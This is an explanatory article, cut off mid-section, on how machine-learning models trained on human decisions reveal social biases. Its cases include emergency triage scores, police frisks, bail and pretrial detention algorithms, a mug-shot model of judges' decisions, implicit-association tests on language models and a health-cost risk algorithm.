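# Social biases revealed by machine-learning models: cases and how far model outputs can measure attitudes

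## What it means for a model to reveal a bias

Machine-learning models are computer programs whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers feed in many past cases, such as court rulings, hospital records, web pages or photographs, and adjust the program until its output matches them. People produced most of those examples, so a model that imitates them well also picks up habits those people never wrote down, such as treating men and women, or Black and white people, differently. Most research on the subject concerns the harm such models do when companies or courts use them. A smaller body of research uses models to study the people behind the examples, since a model that has absorbed their biases may reveal them.

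Emergency triage is a simple example. When a patient arrives, a nurse assigns a score from 1 (needs resuscitation at once) to 5 (not urgent). For *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025), Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues used records of more than 140,000 admissions to the Bordeaux University Hospital to train a language model (a program that learns to predict text) to give the score the nurse had given. A second language model rewrote the records to swap each patient's sex, leaving symptoms and vital signs unchanged. The first model then scored both versions. The swap changed 8.4% of the scores, and the female version was about 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get a less urgent score. In American hospital records, the difference was 2.2 points.

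### How a model picks up a pattern nobody asked for

Developers train a model to predict a particular quantity, called its target. In Bordeaux the target was the nurse's score, which may differ from how ill the patient was. Training only reduces prediction errors. If nurses gave women slightly less urgent scores than men with the same symptoms, a model that uses the patient's sex makes slightly fewer errors than one that ignores it, so training favors using it. The same applies to models trained on text and images. When writers mention one group alongside crime more often than another group, a program that predicts their next word is more accurate if it reproduces that link.

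Deleting the sensitive fact doesn't always remove the pattern, because other details can reveal that fact. In the triage study, when Guerra-Adames and colleagues retrained their model on the American records with every sign of sex removed, the gap between men's and women's average predicted scores fell from 0.033 of a point to 0.0005, with no loss of accuracy.

A model can also make visible a pattern too faint to see in the raw records. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, explain why with a small equation for whether someone clicks on a post:

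c = α + δg + x + z

Here α is a baseline, g marks a post by someone outside the reader's own group, x stands for the post's recorded features, z for everything unrecorded, and δ for the bias. In raw clicks, the noise from z can hide δ. A prediction averages over many posts with the same g and x, so most of the noise cancels and δ is easier to see. But if readers avoid only some posts by outsiders, averaging may lead the model to lower its predictions for all of them, including posts that readers would have been happy to see.

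### Three meanings of bias

People use "bias" to mean a difference between groups, a difference that legitimate factors do not justify, or a prejudiced attitude. Police stops in New York show how much these meanings can differ. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.2 million pedestrian stops between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. This is a difference between groups of 13 to 14 percentage points, but legitimate factors could in principle explain it.

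The usual way to look for bias is to adjust for everything on record, which shrinks the gap to 3 or 4 points. Jung and colleagues think this adjusts for too much. For example, "furtive movements", a box on the officers' form, is correlated with race but is a poor predictor of who has a weapon. Adjusting for it hides part of what the analyst is trying to measure. They borrow the point from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The diploma had little to do with doing the job well, and requiring it excluded many Black employees. Controlling for diplomas could have removed the discrimination from the statistics.

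Their alternative adjusts only for the risk that would justify a frisk. A model first estimates R = Pr(W = 1 | X), the probability that a person carries a weapon (W) given the recorded information (X). The analyst then compares how often officers frisked people of different races who had the same R. By that measure, officers frisked Black and Hispanic people more often than equally risky white people, by about 15 percentage points. This gap is larger than the raw one because the white people whom officers stopped were, on average, more likely to be armed. The estimates of R may be wrong, because analysts know who carried a weapon only among those whom officers frisked, and officers see things that no form records. Jung and colleagues calculated that large gaps would remain even if their risk estimates were off, on average, by half the overall rate at which frisks turned up weapons, which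 was 1.7%.

None of these figures measures an attitude. As Jung and colleagues say, a rule can produce an unjustified gap even when officers apply it without hostility. A federal court found in *Floyd v. City of New York* that the police had carried out such stops with racial animus, but that was a separate finding about purpose.

It is easy to confuse one meaning with another. In 2015 Amazon tested, and soon scrapped, a hiring tool that favoured men's résumés. Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* quotes the marketing professor Carey Morewedge, who attributes this to bias among Amazon's managers, and the article notes that women made up 39% of the workforce. Morewedge may be right, but the 39% figure shows only a difference between groups. Without knowing who applied and how qualified they were, we can't infer that the difference was unjustified, let alone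 what the managers thought.

### Implicit bias and the Implicit Association Test

Psychologists also distinguish explicit bias, which a person consciously holds and can report, from implicit bias, a difference in automatic associations with social groups that researchers measure indirectly. The idea of implicit bias comes from Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji. *Implicit association tests for all* recounts their proposal that past experience leaves traces which affect behaviour but which people may be unable to detect through introspection, so a questionnaire would miss them.

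Greenwald and collaborators then developed the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, which uses sorting speed to infer associations. A participant sorts words or pictures with two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share the other with unpleasant words. Another round reverses the pairings. Faster sorting in the first round is taken as evidence of a stronger association between flowers and pleasantness. The race version uses white and Black people instead of flowers and insects. People who sincerely report egalitarian views often show a bias on it. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, note that implicit and explicit scores correlate only weakly.

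For most of the test's history, researchers have disagreed about what the score means. The traditional view is that it reveals an unconscious personal attitude. Others think it reflects patterns in a person's surroundings, so that someone who has seen a group's name next to words about crime for years will connect the two quickly, whatever they believe. Repeated testing gives this second view some support. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* cites a study in which people's race IAT scores two months apart correlated at only .44, compared with .88 for the preferences they reported, while the group's average hardly changed. Some psychologists conclude that implicit bias is more a property of places and situations than of individuals, a view known as the "bias of crowds".

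This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a noisy measure of a stable personal trait would also produce unstable individual scores and steady averages. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* quotes defenders of the view that the IAT measures a personal trait, who concede that validation is incomplete but call the test "the best available candidate for measuring automatic judgment at the person level".

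Allidina, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupling the Conflicting Evaluative Meanings in Automatically Activated Race-Based Associations*, gave people the race IAT and a second IAT on associations with oppression. People with stronger associations with oppression tended to score higher on the race IAT but report less prejudice. So part of a "biased" score can come from knowing that a group has been badly treated.

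The dispute matters for models because the rival interpretation does not require an attitude. A program trained on the same text that people read can learn the same associations without feeling any dislike.

### Why output cannot show that a bias was unconscious

A nurse who discounts women's pain records the same number whether or not the nurse is aware of doing so, so a model fitted only to those records can't be used to distinguish automatic from deliberate bias. To separate the two, researchers have to vary the conditions under which people choose.

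In a laboratory experiment by Agan and colleagues, participants picked films that strangers had recommended. The researchers randomly assigned each stranger a name that signalled either the participant's own group or another. People favoured their own group, especially when the researchers rushed them. A recommendation algorithm trained on the rushed choices was more biased than one trained on the unhurried choices. The Becker Friedman Institute reports in its summary of the work that the bias was easier to detect in the algorithm than in the participants' own responses. The evidence that the bias was automatic comes entirely from the random assignment to rushing. An algorithm trained on one undivided set of choices would have shown a bias but not where it came from. Even in this experiment, "automatic" means only that the choices were hurried, and hurried people may still know what they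 are doing.

The same team also audited Facebook, where the evidence is weaker. News Feed, which orders friends' posts, ranked posts by friends of another race lower than users' stated preferences warranted. People You May Know, which suggests new friends, showed no detectable bias of this kind. The researchers found the same difference between the two algorithms in India, where they tested for bias between Hindus and Muslims. Users reported that they scroll through posts more automatically than they choose friends, which fits the theory, but the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

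### Putting the same question twice

Discrimination by a person is hard to prove in a single case. An employer who rejected a woman cannot forget that decision and judge the same application as a man's. Researchers get around this with audit studies, which send matched applicants to real decision makers. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes two famous ones. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés that were identical except for the name, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman recruited 38 testers, who wore similar clothes and followed a script, to bargain at about 150 car dealerships. Dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men. Audit studies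 take a lot of work, and their results are averages over many decision makers.

It is easy to repeat the test with a model. An investigator can change one fact, run the program again and compare the two answers, thousands of times if needed. This is central to the case that Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) make in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* for using algorithms to help detect discrimination. The builders of an algorithm must specify things that a human decision maker can leave vague, and investigators can then examine what was specified. The paper also says that algorithms as now applied can increase the risk of discrimination, and its argument depends on changes in law and regulation that would give investigators access to the training data, the target and the training procedure. The data show whose cases the builders included, the target shows what they chose to predict,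 and the procedure shows which facts they let the model use. An outsider who can only submit cases and read the answers may find a disparity without being able to tell what caused it.

Their case is strongest for algorithms that make decisions themselves. Using a model to investigate the people it imitates is a further step. Ludwig and Mullainathan later took it with judges and mug shots, and their model picked up facial features nobody had named. When a model is used this way, researchers put the altered question to the model and can only guess how the person would answer it.

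Changing one fact also may not isolate its effect. An unfamiliar name may suggest poverty as well as race, so it is unclear what employers were reacting to, and holding neighbourhood and everything else fixed probably understates the disadvantage that applicants meet in practice. In the triage study, changing only the wording of the notes shifted scores towards more urgent by 10 to 12 points, whether a man became a woman or a woman a man. Changing only the sex field shifted scores towards less urgent by 3.8 points, again in both directions. Guerra-Adames and colleagues infer that wording and sex field pull the predictions in opposite directions. However, a shift that is the same whichever way the sex is swapped can hardly be a preference for one sex, and looks more like an effect of the editing. The shifts are also several times larger than the 1.1-point effect they report when wording and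 sex field change together.

### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

*People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) reports nine experiments, with more than 6,000 participants, on whether people accept the evidence of their own bias when a model has copied it faithfully. In a typical experiment, participants rated how likely they were to rent each of several Airbnb listings, which showed a star rating and a host's name that research had found to be distinctively white or African American. Other versions used Lyft drivers, whose photographs showed their age, gender and attractiveness.

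The researchers then told participants how the irrelevant feature, such as the host's race, might have influenced ratings. They showed participants a set of ratings and asked them to judge, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely it was that bias had affected them. Some participants saw their own ratings, labelled as their own. Others saw their own ratings falsely labelled as an algorithm's or another person's. A further group saw the output of a real algorithm trained on their ratings.

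People saw more bias in ratings they believed came from an algorithm than in their own, even when the ratings were identical. They saw about as much bias in the algorithm's ratings as in other people's. Morewedge's own account, in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, adds that the result held when participants could earn a cash bonus for matching the judgment of someone else who had seen the same ratings, and that it held for participants in the disadvantaged group. People thought star ratings, a legitimate reason to prefer one listing over another, influenced them and the algorithm equally.

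Morewedge's explanation is that people judge themselves by what they remember thinking and judge others by results. They can excuse their own ratings by recalling that they didn't think about race, so they see less bias in themselves than in others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. People have no memory of good intentions behind an algorithm's ratings, so they judge those by results too. Morewedge also told Advanced Science News that people find racial bias less threatening to see in an algorithm than in themselves, in *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* (2024). In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings. They corrected more when the ratings were labelled as an algorithm's, and the ratings ended up less biased.

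The researchers chose a bias that earlier work had documented and described it to participants before asking about it, so the experiments tested recognition of a known bias rather than discovery of a new one. And since a label alone changed how much bias people saw, they could also see bias in an algorithm where there is none.

### What to ask of each case

What a model's bias reveals depends on the data the model was trained on. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested five general-purpose language models, none fitted to one hospital's decisions, on triage cases in which only the patient's sex was swapped. DeepSeek-V3.1 undertriaged the female version about twice as often as the male one (a ratio of 2.15), Gemini-3-Flash showed a smaller gap in the same direction (1.34), and another model leaned slightly the other way (0.92). If all five had simply inherited one bias from nurses, they should at least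 agree on its direction, so these results are evidence about the models.

The Bordeaux model is more likely to reflect its hospital, because its lean appeared almost entirely in records where the triage nurse was a woman, and it could hardly have learned that pattern from general web text. But its developers had started from a general-purpose model. When they tried a smaller model trained only on hospital records, one of two measures of asymmetry barely changed and the other dropped from 1.01 points to 0.37, so part of the lean may have come from outside the hospital.

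It also matters whether the pattern was unknown, suspected or already measured. Earlier studies had found that women with acute coronary syndrome get less urgent triage scores than men, so the triage model's result matched what clinicians had reason to expect. This match makes the method more credible. A pattern that nobody had suspected is more interesting but needs more checking.

Checking a model's outputs requires a reference, such as ground truth or a human baseline. Ground truth is an independent record of how things are, such as a census. Frisks have a partial ground truth, because a search either turns up a weapon or doesn't. Triage has none, because there is no accepted standard for which score each patient should have had. A human baseline is the set of answers people give to the same task. The Bordeaux model's triage scores agreed with the nurses' at 0.718, on a scale where 1 is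 perfect agreement, and published figures for agreement between human experts range from 0.61 to 0.81.

The dispute over the IAT is about construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is said to measure, and the problem is worse when the subject is a chatbot. Apsel and Jones used a version of the test in which a language model assigns, for example, a man's or a woman's name to each word in a list of career and family words. Scores run from −1 to 1, and positive scores mean stereotyped pairings. Across fifteen stereotypes and four families of models, the average score fell from 0.488 to 0.299 when the models worked through intermediate reasoning before answering. Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 0.589 to 0.181, while Llama 3.3's did not change. Scores showed no such drop for words without social content, although Apsel and Jones had suspected that reasoning weakens learned associations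 in general. It is therefore unclear whether the lower scores reflect weaker associations or a caution about stereotypes that developers instil in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant and discourages offensive answers.

The hardest question is whether a model copied, altered or enlarged a human pattern (researchers call enlargement "bias amplification"). Answering it requires the same measurement on the people and on the model. The agreement of 0.718 in Bordeaux was measured only on the original records. The nurses never received the swapped records, so Guerra-Adames and colleagues present their 1.1 points as a hypothesis about nurses that clinicians have yet to test.

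## Judges and mug shots: facial features no one had named

Clinicians already had reason to suspect the pattern in the Bordeaux triage scores. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan tried to use a model to find unsuspected influences on a decision.

Ludwig and Mullainathan studied pretrial detention. In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The wait usually lasts two to four months and sometimes close to a year, and spending it in jail affects people's families, their livelihoods and their chances of pleading guilty. By law, judges must base the decision on the risk of flight or rearrest. Researchers have found that it also varies with the defendant's race, the weather, whether the hearing falls on the defendant's birthday and whether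 the judge's favourite football team has just lost. Someone had to think of each of these influences before it could be tested, and Ludwig and Mullainathan wanted a procedure that would generate new ideas to test.

### A model of the judge

Their data came from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. They collected arrest records from January 2017 to January 2020, along with court records and the mug shots the sheriff's office posts online. After they dropped cases with missing photographs and other problems, more than 51,000 remained. About 79% of the people arrested were men and 69% were Black. Judges detained 23.3% of them.

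Ludwig and Mullainathan's model uses a defendant's face to predict what the judge will decide, not how the defendant will later behave. They stress the difference because a program that claimed to read criminality from a face would revive phrenology, the discredited practice of judging character from the shape of the head.

One model used the written record (the current charge, prior record, age and gender), and another used only the pixels of the mug shot. The two were then combined. Training used 22,696 cases. The main results come from 9,604 others, and no defendant appears in both groups.

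They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen detained defendant gets a higher predicted probability of detention than a randomly chosen released one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The combined model scored 0.780 and the face alone scored 0.625, so the face reached

(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 44.6%

of the combined model's improvement over guessing. Another common measure, R², is the share of the variation in decisions that a model accounts for. It was 0.11 for the combined model and 0.03 for the face, a ratio of 27%. This is the basis for the claim that the face explains between a quarter and nearly a half of the predictable variation.

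That claim covers only the predictable part of judges' decisions. Even with all the data, the combined model left 89% of the variation in decisions unexplained. Judges are inconsistent, and they also hear information missing from the model's data, such as the police account of the arrest. The face's share also partly overlaps with the written record's, since a photograph shows a person's sex and approximate age.

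Still, judges detained defendants in the quarter with the highest face-based predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the lowest quarter. Part of this gap reflects sex, because the model's predictions were on average about 12 points higher for men than for women.

### Ruling out what people already knew

To check whether the model had only rediscovered familiar biases, Ludwig and Mullainathan paid online participants to rate the mug shots for skin tone and for four traits that psychologists had already linked to how people react to faces: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also included race, age and sex.

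A list like this can never be complete, so the researchers also asked people to guess, because a guess can draw on everything a person notices in a face, including things the person can't put into words. Participants saw pairs of real mug shots, matched on sex, race and approximate age, and picked the defendant they thought the judge had detained. They earned a bonus for each correct answer and learned after each pair whether they were right. They were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance.

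Together, these factors accounted for 22% of the variation in the model's predictions. The remaining 78% could have been noise or something new that influenced judges. To find out, Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether the predictions still helped to explain judges' decisions after adjusting for all the known factors. A prediction 10 points higher went with a detention rate about 7 points higher before adjustment and about 6 points higher after it. Most of what the model had picked up about judges' decisions was therefore not explained by the known factors.

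The guesses are a weaker check than they seem. If people's guesses are little better than chance, adjusting for them can't remove much, even if people have a vague sense of what matters. The result shows that participants could not make good use of the pattern, but they may still have had some inkling of it.

### Morphing a face

At this point the researchers knew that something in the face mattered but not what it was. They couldn't find out by reading the model, because it has a huge number of parameters attached to individual pixels. A common remedy is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a prediction. When Ludwig and Mullainathan tried one on a model that predicts age, it highlighted almost the whole face. A saliency map also doesn't show how a feature would have to change to alter the prediction. Comparing real mug shots of people with high and low predictions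 doesn't help much either, because any two faces differ in many ways that have nothing to do with detention.

They therefore made pairs of artificial faces that differed as little as possible except in the predicted chance of detention. This method, which they call morphing, needs two models.

One model predicts detention from a face. The other is a generative adversarial network, which consists of two programs trained against each other. The first program produces images, and the second learns to distinguish them from real mug shots. As both improve, the images become more realistic. After training, the first program can turn any point in a mathematical space into a believable mug shot, and nearby points produce similar faces.

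To morph a face, the researchers picked a point in that space and calculated the direction in which predicted detention rose fastest. They moved a small step in that direction and repeated the calculation, hundreds of times for each finished image. Moving in the opposite direction lowered the prediction. Changing the pixels directly would also have changed the prediction, but the image would soon have stopped looking like a face. In one example, two versions of the same artificial man had predicted detention rates of 13% and 41%.

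The researchers first tried the method on age, where they knew the right answer. They showed participants pairs of faces morphed to look older or younger, without saying what the difference was. After ten practice pairs, participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

### Why strangers named the features

Ludwig and Mullainathan decided not to interpret the detention pairs themselves because of what they call the Rorschach test problem, after the inkblots in which people see whatever is on their minds. If two experienced researchers had studied the pictures and come up with an idea, nobody could have told whether it came from the pictures or from what they already had in mind.

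Instead, they showed 50 morphed pairs to each of 54 online participants. The participants guessed which face belonged to the defendant more likely to go to jail, earned money for correct answers and learned after each guess whether they were right. At first they did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs they were right 67% of the time. They then described the difference between the faces in their own words. Three research assistants who did not know the findings sorted these descriptions into categories.

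Nearly 40% of the participants described how tidy or scruffy the person looked. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this feature "well-groomed".

Agreement among strangers is better evidence than one researcher's impression, but the strangers might all have shared a stereotype about the kind of person who goes to jail. To address this, the researchers had a separate group of 343 people rate the real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. The model's predictions were lower for better-groomed defendants, so the feature participants had named in the artificial faces was also related to its predictions for real ones. Individual ratings were very noisy (two people's ratings of the same face had a correlation of only 0.14), so the researchers averaged about eleven ratings for each photograph in the test data.

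Grooming accounted for only about 2.5% of the variation in the model's predictions. To look for other features, the researchers had to stop grooming from dominating the pictures again. They built a new training set in which they matched each detained defendant with a released one who was equally well groomed and had a similar skin tone. A model trained on this set could not use grooming to tell the two groups apart, so it had to rely on other features.

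Ludwig and Mullainathan morphed faces with the new model and showed the pairs to 52 participants. About 22% of the comments described a wider, rounder or fuller face, a feature the researchers call "heavy-faced". Predictions were lower for fuller faces, and the feature accounted for 3.8% of the variation in predictions. The procedure could be repeated, though each round makes it harder to find well-matched defendants.

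The two new features and all the known ones together accounted for 27% of the variation in the model's predictions. Much of what the model used may still be unnamed. Some of it may remain so, because morphing shows only what the image generator can draw, and participants need a concept for a feature before they can name it.

### How much the features matter

Both features were related to judges' decisions as well as to the model's predictions. The predictions are often wrong, so a feature could be related to them without being related to the decisions. The table compares the gaps in detention rates, with the group that judges detained more often listed first.

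| Defendants compared | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Highest and lowest quarter of face-based predictions | 20.4 |
| Men and women | 10.2 |
| Least and most heavy-faced quarter | 7.0 |
| Least and most well-groomed quarter | 5.5 |
| People arrested for violent and for nonviolent crimes | 4.8 |

Grooming goes with a larger gap than a violent charge does. But the comparison somewhat favours the facial features, because it covers only the best-groomed and worst-groomed defendants and leaves out the middle half, while the violent and nonviolent groups include everybody.

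The evidence is also stronger for heavy-facedness than for grooming. Before any adjustment, each extra point on the nine-point grooming scale went with a detention rate 2.0 percentage points lower. When Ludwig and Mullainathan adjusted for demographics, the four psychological traits, people's guesses and heavy-facedness, the difference fell to 1.0 point and was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. The corresponding figure for heavy-facedness hardly changed, from 2.3 to 2.2 points. The grooming figure may have fallen because people judge a tidy person to be more competent, so that adjusting for perceived competence removes part of the effect of grooming. The same danger of adjusting for too much came up with the New York police stops.

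Researchers who run many analyses on the same data can also mistake chance patterns for real ones. To guard against this, Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside 19,009 cases and did not analyze them until the journal had accepted the paper. The main findings held up in those cases. However, the cases came from the same county as the rest of the data, and Ludwig and Mullainathan recommend looking for further features in data from other places.

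### Did people in the courts already know?

A pattern that is new to researchers may already be familiar to people who work in courthouses, so Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide whom to detain. The staff talked about prior records, judges' misunderstandings of the law and their failure to appreciate the circumstances behind a criminal record. The only aspect of appearance the staff mentioned was race.

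The staff then looked at pairs of real mug shots and guessed whom the judge had detained. They were much better at this than the online participants. In the 360 cases they judged, their guesses explained 1.65% of the variation in decisions, and the model's predictions explained 1.66%. Together the two explained 3.4%, almost exactly the sum. Combining them would have added little if they had been based on the same clues, so the staff and the model were using largely different ones.

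After seeing the photographs, a few of the staff did mention grooming, and one mentioned something like a heavy face. It would therefore be too strong to say that no one had thought of grooming. Few people would be surprised that looking tidy helps in court, but the finding about fuller faces is less expected. The sample was small and came entirely from organisations that help defendants, and judges might have given different answers.

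### Whether appearance is the cause

The evidence described so far is correlational. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that their procedure generates hypotheses and that testing them is a separate task, but they did run one experiment. They randomly varied how well groomed or how full the faces in artificial mug shots looked, and randomly assigned each face a current charge and a prior record. Online participants, playing the judge, chose which of two defendants they would rather detain.

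Participants tended to detain people with worse records, which suggests that they took the task seriously. With the record held constant, they also tended to detain people who were less well groomed or had thinner faces. Changing a defendant's grooming affected their choices as much as a change of 4 percentile points in predicted rearrest risk, and changing facial fullness affected them as much as a change of 6 points.

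Because the researchers assigned the faces at random, appearance must have caused these choices. But the participants were not judges, and nobody's freedom depended on what they chose. They also compared two photographs side by side, which may draw more attention to looks than a hearing for one defendant does.

In real cases, a scruffy photograph may be a sign of addiction, mental illness or poverty, and a judge might respond to those rather than to the defendant's appearance. Ludwig and Mullainathan adjusted for whether the arrest was for drugs and for participants' ratings of each defendant's mental health and socioeconomic status, and both features were still related to judges' decisions. But these ratings are strangers' impressions of a photograph and may be far from a person's actual health or income.

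Poverty is a particular worry because of how the study defines detention. A defendant counts as released if the judge let them go on a promise to return, or if they paid cash bail within three days of arrest. If a judge sets the same bail for two people and only one can pay in time, the data show one release and one detention, although the judge treated them alike. If poorer people tend to look less well groomed in their mug shots, grooming would be related to detention even if judges never looked at anyone's face. The experiment can't settle this, because its participants decided directly whether to detain someone, without setting bail.

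The police account of the arrest raises a similar problem. Someone arrested after a fight may look dishevelled in the photograph, and the judge may have heard about the fight even though it was not in the model's data.

Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest ways to test in real courts whether a defendant's appearance affects the judge's decision. In Chicago, for example, defendants appear by video while everyone else is in the courtroom, and the court has changed the size of the screens. Researchers could vary the screen size deliberately and see whether appearance matters less when the defendant is harder to see. They could also help some defendants tidy up before their hearings.

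### Whether the face carries information about risk

Judges are meant to assess risk, so using the face would be less of an error if it were informative about risk, and to some extent it seems to be. Among released defendants, a face-based prediction 10 points higher was associated with a rearrest rate about 6 points higher.

Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that this relationship is too weak to explain how judges behave. Their reasoning starts from two measurements. When the face-based prediction rises by one unit, the probability of detention rises by 0.6963. When a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest rises by one unit, the probability of detention rises by 0.6103. If judges used the face purely as a clue to risk, one unit of the face-based prediction would have to correspond to

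0.6963 / 0.6103 = 1.141

units of risk. Among the 76.7% of defendants who went free, it corresponded to only 0.6127. Nobody knows the figure for the 23.3% in jail, because they had no opportunity to be rearrested. Call it A. For the average across all defendants to reach 1.141,

0.767 × 0.6127 + 0.233 × A = 1.141

which gives A = 2.88, nearly five times the figure for released defendants. Among people in jail, those with faces in the highest quarter of predictions would then have a rearrest risk 59 percentage points above those in the lowest quarter. The difference in rearrest risk between people arrested for felonies and for less serious crimes is only 7.8 points. Ludwig and Mullainathan find a figure of 59 implausible and tentatively conclude that judges are making errors.

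The calculation assumes that judges respond to risk they see in a face as strongly as they respond to the predicted risk of rearrest. If the defendants in jail were like those who went free, the same calculation would attribute roughly half of the relationship between face and detention to risk. Even that estimate is uncertain, because rearrest depends on whom the police choose to arrest, and faces may influence those choices too.

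Separate evidence, which doesn't concern faces, suggests that judges misjudge risk. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

### When the decision hides the outcome

The unknown A is an example of the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Court records can show whether released defendants miss a court date or commit a crime, but nobody learns what detained defendants would have done if released. The same problem arises when a bank refuses a loan or a doctor decides against a test.

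This is a serious problem for an algorithm that predicts misconduct, but it did not affect the training of the Mecklenburg model, because every case has a decision. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, found a way around the problem using 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013.

The researchers trained an algorithm to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested, using the current charge and criminal history but not race, ethnicity or gender. They set a risk threshold below which the algorithm recommended release, chosen so that it would release 73% of defendants, the same share as the judges did. The rate at which it recommended release was 10.4 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants.

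Black and white defendants might have differed in risk, so the researchers wanted to compare people with the same potential for misconduct, meaning people who would behave the same way if released. They defined discrimination as

Δ = (T_w − T_b)(1 − μ) + (F_w − F_b)μ

Here T is the share of defendants recommended for release among those who would not commit misconduct if released, and F is the same share among those who would. The letters w and b stand for white and Black defendants, and μ is the proportion of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released. T, F and μ can't be counted directly because no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

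The solution relies on New York assigning cases to the 268 judges almost at random within a given court and period, so that judges see similar defendants on average. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the rate for all defendants. No judge releases everyone, but some come fairly close. Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, separately for white and Black defendants, and extended the trends to a release rate of 100%. They did the same for the proportion of defendants who both committed misconduct and had a recommendation for release.

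They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. Defendants who would commit misconduct but whom the algorithm would still release made up 22.6% of all white defendants and 21.3% of all Black defendants. Dividing these figures by the first pair gives the algorithm's release rate among people who would commit misconduct, which was about 65% for white defendants and 49% for Black defendants. Among people who would not commit misconduct, the gap also favoured white defendants but was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

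Overall, the algorithm recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This is 76% of the original 10.4-point gap. A simpler formula, inspired by a risk assessment that many courts use, produced a gap of 6.7 points.

The method depends on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges, which nobody can check directly. The correction made little difference, because when Arnold and colleagues used only released defendants, their estimate was just 1.2 points lower. "Misconduct" is also an imperfect measure of behaviour, because it includes new arrests. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the gap between people who behave alike is probably larger than 7.9 points.

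### Why leaving out race did not help

In a follow-up, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, explain how an algorithm can disadvantage Black defendants without knowing their race. For an algorithm that adds up weighted inputs, such as the number of prior convictions, the racial gap in risk scores among people with the same potential for misconduct is

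Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … + Γₖβₖ

Each β is the weight the algorithm gives to an input. Each Γ is the difference in that input between Black and white defendants who have the same potential for misconduct. In New York, Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential. A prior felony conviction predicts misconduct, so the algorithm gives it a positive weight, and Black defendants get higher scores. Nearly all the inputs the researchers examined had the same effect. The scores were 2.5 percentage points, or 8%, higher for Black defendants.

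Developers can also use the formula to remove the gap, by subtracting Γ from each input for Black defendants before training. When Arnold and colleagues did this and also corrected for the unseen outcomes, the algorithm's average squared error fell by 12.1%. However, the algorithm has to use race explicitly to make the subtraction, and its legal status is unclear.

Biased policing and prosecution in the past could explain why Black defendants have longer records than other defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The researchers use this as their example, but their calculation works whatever the reason for the difference, so it can't establish that bias was the cause.

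The same team studied New York's human judges in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021). They attribute about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to judges treating people with the same potential for misconduct differently by race. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, which means judging individuals by the average for their group. For the algorithm, the corresponding share was 76%, even though it was designed to predict misconduct and was not instructed to imitate judges. Someone who saw only its recommendations might have thought it had copied the judges' prejudice, but differences in defendants' records were enough to produce the gap.

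## Health care: what spending records and X-ray grades left out

The New York bail algorithm had to predict recorded misconduct, because nobody observes every offence. Developers in health care likewise have no direct measure of how ill a person is or how badly a knee is damaged, so they use a recorded substitute, or proxy, such as medical bills for illness or a radiologist's grade for knee damage. When a proxy misses more illness or damage in one group than in another, a model can predict the proxy accurately and still underestimate that group's needs. Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the mug-shot study, worked on two studies that found such gaps. One audited an algorithm that hospitals were already using, and the other trained a new model.

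### Choosing patients by predicted cost

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated health needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to decide who needs them most. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited one of the largest health-risk algorithms. They used an academic hospital's records from 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 insured patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The algorithm gave each patient a yearly risk score. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

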